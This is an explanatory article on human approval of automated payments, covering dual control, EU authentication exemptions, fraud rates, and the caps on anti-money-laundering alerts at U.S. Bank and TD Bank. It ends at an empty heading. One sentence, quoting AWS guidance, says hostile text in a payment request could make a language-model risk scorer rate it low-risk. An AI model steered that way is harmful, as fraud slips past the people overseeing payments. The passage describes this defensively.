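# Human approval of automated payments, and how frequent alerts weaken it

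## Why automated payments stop for a person

Most payments that companies and banks make now begin in software. A program works out what the company owes, to whom and by when, and prepares the transfer. More recently, AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own, have begun to do the same. Many of these systems cannot complete certain payments until a person decides, which engineers call having a *human in the loop*. An *approval gate* is the point where the system holds a payment until someone approves or rejects it. An *approval threshold* is the limit that triggers this hold, and an *alert* is a notice that a payment has met some rule or score and may need review. A gate is useful only if the person examines the payment, and people do this less reliably as requests increase.

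### One payment run

A manufacturer might pay its suppliers every Thursday using software from SAP, the German business-software company, with staff entering invoices as they arrive. SAP's training lesson *Executing an Automatic Payment Run* describes the steps. Someone chooses which open invoices to consider, the payment method and the date. The program then proposes a list of suppliers with the invoices that are due. Staff can open any line, change the terms or block the payment. Once they have verified the list, they schedule the payment run, which creates the payment documents and updates the ledgers. A separate program then generates the payment file. A company can require formal approval before this last step. In SAP's support instructions for its cloud product, the system holds the batch and generates no payment until someone gives a first approval and, depending on the configuration,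 a second.

All of this happens before release, when a mistake only wastes time. The bank's own process begins after release. The OCC's *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook for examiners of US national banks, lists the typical steps, which include initiation, authentication, authorization, clearing, settlement and reconciliation. It also lists "approval", but this means that the payer's bank verifies that the account holds enough money or credit, which needs no human judgment. A bank can hold a payment for a person to review during execution, for instance if a filter finds a possible sanctions violation. It can also ask a person to review a payment afterwards, at reconciliation, when staff compare records and look for amounts that do not match.

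Accountants call a check before an event a preventive control and a check after it a detective control. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US government's standard, emphasizes putting preventive controls first.

### What the gate is for

The most obvious reason to require human approval is that people and programs enter wrong amounts. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, traced the error to four small transfers bound for an escrow account in Brazil. A sanctions check had stopped them in mid-March. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them manually on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen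 was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official assigned to check the entry also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment some hours later.

No money left the bank. A Citi spokesperson told Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that a payment of that size could not actually have gone out and that other controls would have stopped it. That is probably right, so the case is a poor measure of how much money approval gates save. It is better evidence about the checker, who approved an amount nobody could have intended. Gandel and Franklin saw an internal report listing ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citi in 2024, and 13 the year before. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators,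 so outsiders can't tell how common they are across the industry.

Errors are much harder to undo when the payment is final. On real-time networks, the payee receives the money immediately and the payer's bank cannot call it back. The OCC warns that customers can send such payments to the wrong recipient by mistake, that banks may be unable to recover the money, and that fraudsters prefer fast transfers for the same reason. Reconciliation can only detect these losses after they have happened.

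Fraud is the third reason. *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes a typical theft. Choice, a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed, sent wires through its bank's website. An employee fell for a phishing email and picked up a virus, which gave the thief the employee's username and password. The virus also let the thief imitate the characteristics of the employee's computer, which the bank's software checked as well. On March 17, 2010, the thief ordered a transfer of $440,000 to Cyprus. The order passed every automatic test, and the bank carried it out. A second person at Choice who knew that the company had no reason to send the money might have stopped the transfer.

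### Dual control

BancorpSouth had offered Choice *dual control*, a rule that one person enters a payment and a second person approves it. Banks also call this maker-checker or four eyes. Under BancorpSouth's version, when a user submitted a payment order, the website held it in a queue instead of sending it to the bank. A second authorized user then had to log in with a separate username and password and approve it. One user could enter an order in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon.

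Requiring two people to approve a payment protects a company because they act independently. A thief needs two sets of credentials, and Wollman observed that two employees at one company are quite unlikely to fall for the same scam. A pending order that nobody at the company created is also a warning. The same separation limits dishonest staff, since an employee who can both set up a supplier and pay it can pay an accomplice. A colleague may also catch an honest mistake. Kayhan (2024) gives this reason in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, an article for Citi's clients, noting that even well-trained people are not perfect. US supervisors treat the two-person rule as basic. The NCUA, which regulates credit unions, wants every wire system to require one person to enter a transfer and another to verify and send it.

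Small firms find dual control awkward. Choice turned it down twice. The second time, it explained that one employee was often alone in the office and that dual control would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words", which would have defeated the purpose. Some banks make an exception. Under South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval* rules, a payment skips the second approval if it is below the threshold or if the business has nobody else who can approve it. The payments company Stripe instead bars users from ever approving their own requests, according to its *Set up two-party approvals*. A business with one team member can therefore save approval rules only for actions that an AI agent starts with its own access key, because Stripe counts the agent and the owner as two parties.

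Dual control also determines who pays when something goes wrong. US states have adopted a common statute for wire transfers by businesses, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for verifying orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it met its obligations in good faith, an order that passes the procedure binds the customer "whether or not authorized" (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025). A customer who refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees on record to be bound under a weaker one also takes the risk. Choice had signed such a waiver, so it bore the $440,000 loss under Mississippi's version of the statute. Under the EU's payment services directive, as quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), when a customer denies having authorised a payment,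 the provider has to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded.

### Soft blocks and hard blocks

An approval gate passes the decision to someone. Two related devices apply to the person entering the transaction. A *soft block* is a warning they can override, and a *hard block* is a limit they cannot override.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes between hard and soft blocks on securities orders. A hard block stops any order beyond a set price, value or volume. Traders may not lift it themselves, even with a third party's consent, or avoid it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving the firm's risk management and compliance staff. If the trading desk can override a limit, ESMA does not count it as a hard block, even if the firm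 calls it one. Soft blocks have lower thresholds and alert the trader before the order goes out. ESMA recommends that overriding one should require active input, such as retyping the order's details, and that repeated soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading.

Payment systems use both hard and soft blocks. BancorpSouth let customers cap their daily wires, and its system automatically denied anything over the cap, which is a hard block. A banking app that displays "Are you sure?" and accepts a click uses a soft block. Hard blocks work even when nobody is paying attention, but they also stop legitimate payments, so firms tend to set the limits high and rely on warnings and approvals for payments below them.

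### Kinds of threshold

Choice's lawyers argued that a reasonable bank would have a human being review every payment order. The court rejected this. A senior vice president of the bank had testified that it made tens of thousands of wire transfers for customers who held some 400,000 checking accounts, and that reviewing each one would be impracticable. So a system has to select, and the usual criteria are these:

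- Single amount: any payment of $10,000 or more waits for a second approver.
- Running total: once a day's transfers add up to $50,000, the next one waits.
- Number of payments: the sixth refund within an hour goes to a supervisor.
- New payee: the first transfer to a bank account that the company has never paid before waits.
- Risk score: a fraud model rates every payment from 0 to 100, and a person sees those above 90.

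Each of these checks misses some problems. A thief who knows about a $10,000 limit can send ten payments of $9,900, which a running total would catch. A new-payee rule won't catch a wrong amount sent to an existing supplier. Systems therefore combine checks. Stripe, for example, lets administrators use "and" or "or" to join conditions on the amount, the number of requests, and the person or agent making them. Risk scores can draw on many signals at once, but AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that if a language model produces the score, hostile text in a request could cause it to rate the request as low-risk. It recommends giving fixed rules the final say and treating the model's assessment as an optional addition.

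### The arithmetic of rare fraud

Even a good detector produces mostly wrong alerts when fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90 of the 100 and also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 good payments, or about 5,000. These 5,000 alerts are *false positives*, alerts on legitimate payments. With the 90 real cases, the total is about 5,090 alerts a day. The detector's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are right, is 90 / 5,090, or about 1.8%.

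If each alert takes ten minutes, the bank needs about 848 hours of review a day, or 121 reviewers working seven hours each. Improving the detector helps very unequally, depending on which number improves:

| Detector | Alerts a day | Precision | Hours of review | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90 frauds, flags 0.5% of good payments | 5,090 | 1.8% | 848 | 121 |
| Catches all 100, flags 0.5% | 5,100 | 2.0% | 850 | 121 |
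| Catches 90, flags 0.05% | 590 | 15% | 98 | 14 |

Cutting false positives to a tenth of their current number would greatly reduce the reviewers' workload, whereas perfect detection would barely change it. After that cut, 85% of alerts would still be false.

In the first row, a reviewer gets 42 alerts a day, and only slightly more than half of days include a real fraud. A reviewer who approved all 42 without reading them would be right 98% of the time. But every fraud the detector had caught would go through, and on most of those payments nothing would look wrong when the reviewer approved them.

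Psychologists and engineers have several names for the ways a human reviewer can fail. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention to alerts as they become frequent and mostly wrong. *Habituation* is a weakening response to any stimulus that is repeated without consequence, such as a warning box that appears every morning. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and it can affect a reviewer who is neither tired nor rushed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking.

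Approval failures with different causes call for different remedies. Doubling the number of reviewers would halve each person's workload, but fraud would be just as rare among the payments they check. Extra staff also wouldn't have removed the 15 zeros from Citi's back-up screen, which were a design fault rather than a lapse of attention. AWS warns builders of AI agents that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and that showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasons or likely consequences, turns review into a formality. This is engineering advice that isn't backed by measurements.

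An approval given without checking leaves the same record as a careful review. A checker had approved Citi's $81 trillion entry, and an audit trail showing a name and a time would have looked complete. At BancorpSouth, one of six employees handled each of Choice's wires before it went out, but their job was to route orders to the right beneficiary, and nobody expected them to look for anything odd. The stolen $440,000 went out with the memo "invoice:equipment", though Choice had little use for equipment. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the US audit regulator PCAOB, says that a sign-off on a manager's review of company accounts provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. It tells auditors to find out what steps the reviewer took to investigate a discrepancy, and to repeat the analysis themselves.

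## European payment law: which payments the payer must approve

European Union law requires many payments to wait for the payer's approval. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, banks and other payment providers must apply *strong customer authentication* when someone pays electronically or logs in to a payment account online. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, sets out the details. Much of it consists of exemptions, because interrupting every bus fare and subscription payment would be too disruptive.

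### Two factors and a code for one payment

A payer authenticates by supplying at least two elements from different categories: knowledge (something only the payer knows, such as a PIN), possession (something only the payer has, such as a phone or a card) and inherence (a feature of the payer's body, such as a fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that stealing one doesn't help a thief get the other. This is harder when a single phone is used for both, and the provider must then keep the two separate inside the device and check whether anyone has altered its software.

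The two elements together produce an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. For online and other remote payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, a requirement called *dynamic linking*. Suppose someone orders a coat for €180. Her banking app must show her the amount and the shop's name, and when she confirms with her fingerprint, the code works only for €180 to that shop. If malware then changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.

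In 2010, a thief transferred $440,000 from Choice Escrow's account to Cyprus. The thief needed only a password and a good imitation of an employee's computer, and could then order a transfer of any amount to anyone. Dynamic linking would have required a new code specific to the amount and recipient of that transfer. An employee tricked into supplying the code should at least have seen those details on the screen.

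The protection is weaker when a payer approves many remote payments at once, because the authentication code covers only their total amount and the list of payees. As the European Commission worded the rule, two suppliers' amounts could be swapped without changing the total or the list.

### Payments that can skip the approval

Providers may skip authentication for certain payments, though they remain free to ask. These are the main exemptions, apart from one based on risk scores:

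| Payment | Limit on each payment | When the payer must authenticate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | After €150 in total, or after five payments in a row |
| Low-value remote payment | €30 | After €100 in total, or after five payments in a row |
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | None | When creating or changing the list |
| Recurring payment, same amount and payee | None | For the first payment, and after any change |
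| Transfer between one's own accounts at one provider | None | No set point |
| Fare or parking fee at an unattended machine | None | No set point |

The running totals and counts are meant to catch a thief who splits a large sum into small payments. A provider needs to apply only one of the two. Read literally, both cover only the previous remote payments since the last authentication, not the one being made. The running total therefore lets through at most €130, because a payer who has spent exactly €100 can still make one more payment of €30. The count lets through six payments, or up to €180. With €5 payments, the running total allows 21 payments, worth €105, while the count stops after six, worth €30. A running total is therefore better for limiting how much money can leave, and a count is better for limiting the number of payments.

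The exemptions for trusted payees and recurring payments have no running total. Once a payer has put the electricity company on the trusted list, transfers to it can be of any size and number. The payer approves the company once, when adding it to the list, so this is a version of the new-payee check and likewise doesn't catch wrong amounts.

A separate exemption covers companies that pay through dedicated processes or protocols that consumers can't use. The provider doesn't have to authenticate the payer if the national authority is satisfied that these are at least as secure. A manufacturer's weekly payment run may well use such a channel. In that case, only the people the manufacturer has assigned under its own rules approve the payments.

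### Fraud rates and the €100, €250 and €500 bands

The most elaborate exemption is for *transaction risk analysis*. A provider may skip authentication for a remote payment that its monitoring rates as low-risk, up to an amount that depends on the provider's own fraud rate. The European Commission set these maximum rates:

| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
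| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Both figures include payments that the payer authenticated. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. Auditors check the calculation every year.

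Besides keeping its fraud rate low enough, the provider must score each payment in real time, using the payer's spending history and, if the provider supplied the device or software, location. It must find no sign of abnormal behaviour, malware, an unusual device, a known fraud pattern, or a suspicious location for the payer or payee.

Take a provider with €2 billion of remote card payments a quarter, of which €1 million is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it qualifies for the €250 band. A customer who orders boots for €240 sees no prompt if the risk analysis is clean, while one who orders boots for €260 has to authenticate. To reach the €500 band, the provider would have to cut fraud to €200,000 a quarter. Instead, suppose that fraud rises:

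| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €1.0 million | 0.05% | The provider exempts payments up to €250 |
| 2 | €1.4 million | 0.07% | It reports immediately to its supervisor and describes how it will bring the rate down |
| 3 | €1.3 million | 0.065% | After a second quarter above 0.06%, it must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250 |
| 4 | €1.1 million | 0.055% | It can resume once it has notified the supervisor and supplied evidence |

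The provider's fraud rate stays below 0.13% throughout, so it can still exempt payments of up to €100. If it had been exempting 2 million orders a quarter between €100 and €250, losing the higher exemption would add 2 million approval prompts a quarter.

This arrangement is clever because the number of interruptions depends on measured fraud, so a provider that wants to interrupt payers less often has to get better at detecting fraud. By contrast, a company that makes staff approve every payment above $10,000 has usually just picked a round number, and nothing forces it to reconsider the threshold.

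The exemption has no running total, however, so a thief could place three €240 orders in an afternoon if the scoring didn't flag the pattern as abnormal. The formula also doesn't measure whether payers read the prompts they already get, so when the fraud rate rises, the remedy is more prompts even if payers ignore them.

Payers have little reason to read approval prompts closely. A prompt usually concerns a purchase that the payer started seconds earlier, whereas a fraud analyst's alert means that something about a payment looks odd. Fraud is also very rare. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments on European cards in 2024 were fraudulent, or one in 6,500.

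### What the fraud figures show

The EBA and ECB figures cover the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud there totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023, but remained at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of this and cards for €1.3 billion. Fraud made up only 0.001% of the value of credit transfers, against 0.033% for cards, because people and companies transfer such large sums.

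Payers authenticated 40% of electronic card payments by number and 64% by value. Within the EEA, card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, the fraud rate without authentication was three times as high by value.

The rates for remote card payments in the second half of 2024 differ widely by the reason for skipping authentication:

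| Reason | Fraud rate by value |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Corporate process | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Started by the merchant under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |

Remote card payments had an average fraud rate of 0.091% in 2024. Payments exempted after risk analysis had a rate close to that average, and low-value and recurring payments had somewhat higher rates. The EBA and ECB note that most of these rates exceed the 0.033% for all card payments, but that is a harsh comparison because the overall figure includes payments in shops, where fraud is much rarer. The remote average also suggests that a typical card provider would qualify only for the €100 band.

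These figures don't measure the effect of authentication, because providers don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. For example, authenticated credit transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempted ones, but the EBA and ECB don't conclude that authentication is less effective for transfers. Providers authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempted ones go between a customer's own accounts or through corporate channels, which thieves seldom target.

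Card providers exempt payments that look safe, which should lower the fraud rate among exempted payments. But thieves also know the exemptions and target them, which raises it. Exempted payments still have twice as much fraud as authenticated ones, which is some evidence that authentication helps, but isn't enough to determine by how much.

Fraud rates were 17 times higher for card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, than for domestic ones. Differences in authentication can't explain the whole gap, because even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates when they left the EEA. Comparing orders just below and just above €250 at the same provider would be more informative than any of these aggregates.

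Thieves increasingly manipulate payers into making the payment themselves. Such cases accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. A code tied to the amount and payee is little help when the payer has believed a false story and wants to send that amount to that payee. Banks have tried payee-name checks and scam warnings against this kind of fraud.

### Who bears the loss

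Under PSD2, who bears a loss depends on whether the payer authorised the payment, that is, consented to it. If they didn't consent, the provider must normally refund them by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to pay up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen card or phone, and the whole loss if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the provider didn't require strong authentication, the payer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

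So for each exempted payment, the provider takes a risk in exchange for a smoother purchase. Three thefts of €200 show how this works:

- A thief uses stolen card details for an online order, and the shopper's bank has exempted it. The bank has to refund the shopper.
- A thief steals a phone, knows the PIN and passes authentication. The owner didn't consent, so the bank still owes a refund, unless it can prove gross negligence.
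- A caller posing as a police officer persuades the account holder to approve a transfer. Banks generally treat this as authorised, and the account holder loses the money.

According to the EBA and ECB, users bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, but only 38% of losses from card fraud. Users bore more than 80% of transfer losses in most countries, but about 59% in Austria, where providers covered about 40%.

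Part of this may come from treating authentication as consent. The EBA and ECB suspect that some providers consider every authenticated payment authorised, and acknowledge that authentication does not automatically imply authorisation. Under PSD2, a record of the payment instrument's use isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. For business wires in the United States, by contrast, passing the agreed security procedure can be enough to bind the customer.

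The distinction matters for the design of approval gates, including those for purchases by AI agents. A prompt gives the payer a chance to catch a fraud and gives the provider evidence that the payer agreed. The provider gets that evidence even if the payer never reads the prompt. A provider that bears the loss on exempted payments but can often pass on the loss from approved ones therefore has less reason to make sure its prompts help payers catch fraud.

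### The new Payment Services Regulation

In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal to shift some of this risk to payment providers. The new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of PSD2. It strengthens providers' duty to monitor payments, including instant transfers in real time, and links refunds to monitoring failures, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Providers will also have to refund one common kind of authorised payment, those that consumers are tricked into making by someone posing as their bank, if the victims report the fraud to the police and the bank.

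The PSR is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's second reading, signature and official publication were still to come. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. *Impact of PSD3* (2026), an April guide from the law firm Clifford Chance, estimated that they would apply from the first half of 2028, but it assumed publication by early summer 2026. If the regulation is published in January 2027, they will apply from about November 2028.

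The €30, €50, €100 and €150 limits on exemptions and the fraud-rate bands have not changed since 2018 and stay in place for now; a 2022 amendment dealt with access to account information instead. The PSR leaves such figures to new technical standards, which the EBA has to draft.

### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

A more general rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions for people to take.

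Article 14 has the modest aim of awareness, and it sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer, no minimum time for each, and no test of whether overseers notice errors. It is stricter only when a system identifies people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, much as in dual control, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

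These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Few payment systems will come under Article 14 even then. Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, and it doesn't list payment approval. The high-risk rules therefore don't cover a model that scores card payments for fraud or, in general, an agent that prepares a company's supplier payments. They would cover a model that decides whether a shopper is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, so Article 14 could apply to a decision to lend someone €200 but not to a decision on the same checkout page to let a payment of that size leave their account without asking them.

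## Money-laundering alerts: thresholds set by the number of reviewers

Banks must also look for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Software flags unusual transactions, and staff decide whether to report them to the authorities. Most of this review happens after the money has moved, so staff are overseeing transactions rather than approving each one. Banks still have to decide how many alerts to send to a limited number of reviewers, and two US criminal cases have revealed how some large banks made that decision.

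### From alert to report

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes the monitoring process at a European bank, based on a two-year study. The bank checks every transaction against 70 to 100 rules. A rule might flag an account that receives several large cash deposits and sends the money abroad the next day. Coordinators distribute the resulting alerts to investigators, who close each one or pass it to a more specialised team. That team can combine several alerts into one case, and either closes the case or files a suspicious activity report.

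In the United States, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or have no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts.

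One alert at U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, shows how this can go wrong. The account comes from U.S. Bancorp's *Form 8-K* (2018), which contains the parent company's agreement with prosecutors and a statement of facts the company had accepted as accurate. In April 2011, the monitoring software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran a large payday-lending business. An analyst found 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000 over about three months, and a series of $50,000 deposits from Tucker's lending companies. On 27 May the analyst sent the branch a list of questions, with answers due on 2 June.

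On the due date, a branch employee replied that he was hesitant to contact the customer "due to the valuable relationship". The analyst then contacted the commercial bankers and, with the 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert without filing a report. The bankers' reply of 7 June didn't explain the cash. U.S. Bank filed its first report on Tucker's accounts in November 2013, after a subpoena. In 2017 a federal court convicted him of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering.

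The analyst noticed the odd transactions and asked sensible questions about them. The review failed because the people who knew the customer didn't answer and the analyst closed the alert anyway, so the failure isn't evidence of alert fatigue.

### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank had two monitoring tools. Security Blanket scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and Queries was a set of 22 rules. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of every alert above a certain score. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped the alerts from the six Queries that produced the most. For wire transfers, staff picked which alerts to investigate, and in June 2013 they reviewed fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers flagged.

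According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the Queries also produced no new alert for an account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the activity. A 2013 review of just three Queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

The bank set these limits to match the number of investigators it had. It employed 25 to 30 for much of the period and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In December 2009, the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". A request for a meeting about hiring went unanswered. After a second memo the following April, the bank eventually hired two more investigators.

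A new officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket limit in 2012. The following February, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, which they had chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The number of reviewers still determined the thresholds, although the bank now nominally selected transactions by risk.

### Testing above and below the line

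Banks can check a threshold by sampling on both sides of it. In *above-the-line testing*, investigators review alerts just over the threshold. If almost none deserve a report, the bank can raise the threshold and save work. In *below-the-line testing*, they review transactions just under the threshold that would normally go unchecked. If many of those deserve a report, the threshold is too high.

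Suppose a bank investigates transactions that score 80 or above. Another 400 transactions a month score between 75 and 79. The bank reviews a sample of 50 of these and finds that 15, or 30%, should be reported. It is probably missing about 120 reportable transactions a month in that band, and it would have to review 400 more alerts a month to find them.

U.S. Bank ran below-the-line tests on several Queries from at least 2007. By October 2009 its staff had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 had led to a report. The officer's memo gave this rate as 26%, but the correct figure is 36%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to a half. In November 2011 the employee who ran the later tests reported rates of 30% to 80% over the past year for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives the average as 50%.

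If a bank sets its threshold by risk, the alerts just above it should be the least productive ones the bank is willing to investigate. U.S. Bank was ignoring a group of transactions for which half of the reviews would have produced a report.

Staff on the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who devised this explanation acknowledged that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. According to the statement that U.S. Bancorp accepted, the main reason was that the tests kept finding reportable activity the bank lacked the resources to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because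 the OCC, the bank's main regulator, could ask to see them. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

The bank later re-examined six months of transactions with the caps removed and some related gaps closed. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, covering $719 million. The rate of about one report for every 11 alerts was far below that in the earlier tests, which sampled only transactions close to the thresholds. Those earlier tests gave the bank good reason to lower the thresholds, but it couldn't use them to estimate how many cases it was missing overall.

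The extra work came to about 4,000 alerts a month, or 126 for each of the 32 investigators the bank had in 2012. By 2018 the bank employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many.

### The penalties

U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $613 million in February 2018: $453 million to the prosecutors, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. Prosecutors filed two criminal charges and deferred them for two years. The sum covered the caps as well as the bank's failures to report Tucker and to monitor Western Union transfers by non-customers. Geoffrey Berman, the US attorney for the Southern District of New York, said the bank had run its monitoring "on the cheap" (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*).

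In 2020, FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. It found that he had failed to take sufficient action after two subordinates told him the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. The penalty gives managers a personal reason to act on such warnings. But a bank that runs below-the-line tests creates evidence against itself if it doesn't have enough staff to follow up the results, so managers who are short of staff may prefer not to test.

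### TD Bank: payments outside the monitoring system

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, the larger problem was that most payments never reached the monitoring software. The bank excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network that carries payments such as wages and bills. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*.

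Below-the-line testing wouldn't have found this gap, because it samples transactions that came close to triggering a rule, and no rule covered these payments. A bank can find such gaps only by listing every type of payment it handles and checking which rules apply to each. TD Bank's regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. Yet the bank added no new rules from at least 2014 until late 2022, according to *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement that the IRS republished.

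For example, from 2018 to 2023 the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a fraudulent scheme that took money for a supposed real-estate company. Nearly half of the transactions involved cheques, which the bank wasn't properly monitoring. FinCEN found that the bank began reporting the scheme only after an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021, and that those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. The bank reported nearly all the rest in 2024.

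TD Bank was also short of reviewers. From 2016 to 2019, its investigations unit had large backlogs of alerts. In 2016 the unit's head told senior managers that it was more than a dozen people short, but recommended waiting to hire. In their annual self-assessments, the officers in charge listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment. In 2022 the bank had fewer anti-money-laundering staff than in 2020, although alerts kept rising.

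The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion in criminal penalties. Civil penalties brought the total to about $3 billion, according to the Justice Department. Three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. Some of the bank's employees helped them, and one network gave staff gift cards worth more than $57,000. More alerts might not have stopped those employees but could have brought the accounts to the attention of investigators elsewhere in the bank.

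### How many alerts are false

Writers on money laundering often state that over 90% of alerts are false positives, or 95% to 98%. Gerlings and Constantiou give both figures, citing a 2020 article by Han and colleagues. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) also give 95% to 98% in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, but cite a 2021 report by Lannoo and Parlour. Neither group measured the figures itself, so they are best read as rough estimates for the industry.

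Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also had data from an unnamed bank on about half a million flagged transfers over roughly a year. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious, so more than 97% of alerts were false. This is firmer evidence than the general estimates, though it comes from a single bank.

Other monitoring systems have had very different results. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts from a set of rules for finding *money mules*, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, 2026).

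| Alerts or transactions reviewed | Share reported or confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| Estimates for the industry | 2% to 5%, or under 10% |
| Eddin and colleagues' bank | Under 3% |
| U.S. Bank, six months re-examined without the caps | About 9% |
| U.S. Bank, just below the line on four Queries | 30% to 80% |
| OCBC's rules for money mules | 61% |

The low figures are to be expected when crime is rare among the monitored payments, but a bank can raise them by looking for something specific. It can also raise them by setting its thresholds so high that only blatant cases trigger alerts, so a low false-positive rate may mean that the bank is missing a lot of crime.

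All these numbers also depend on the reviewers' own decisions, because a "false" alert is normally one that the reviewer closed, and few banks learn whether the customer was innocent. The alert on the account linked to Tucker's brother would have counted as a false positive. If tired reviewers wrongly close real cases, the measured false-positive rate rises and people blame the software.

### Overload and accuracy

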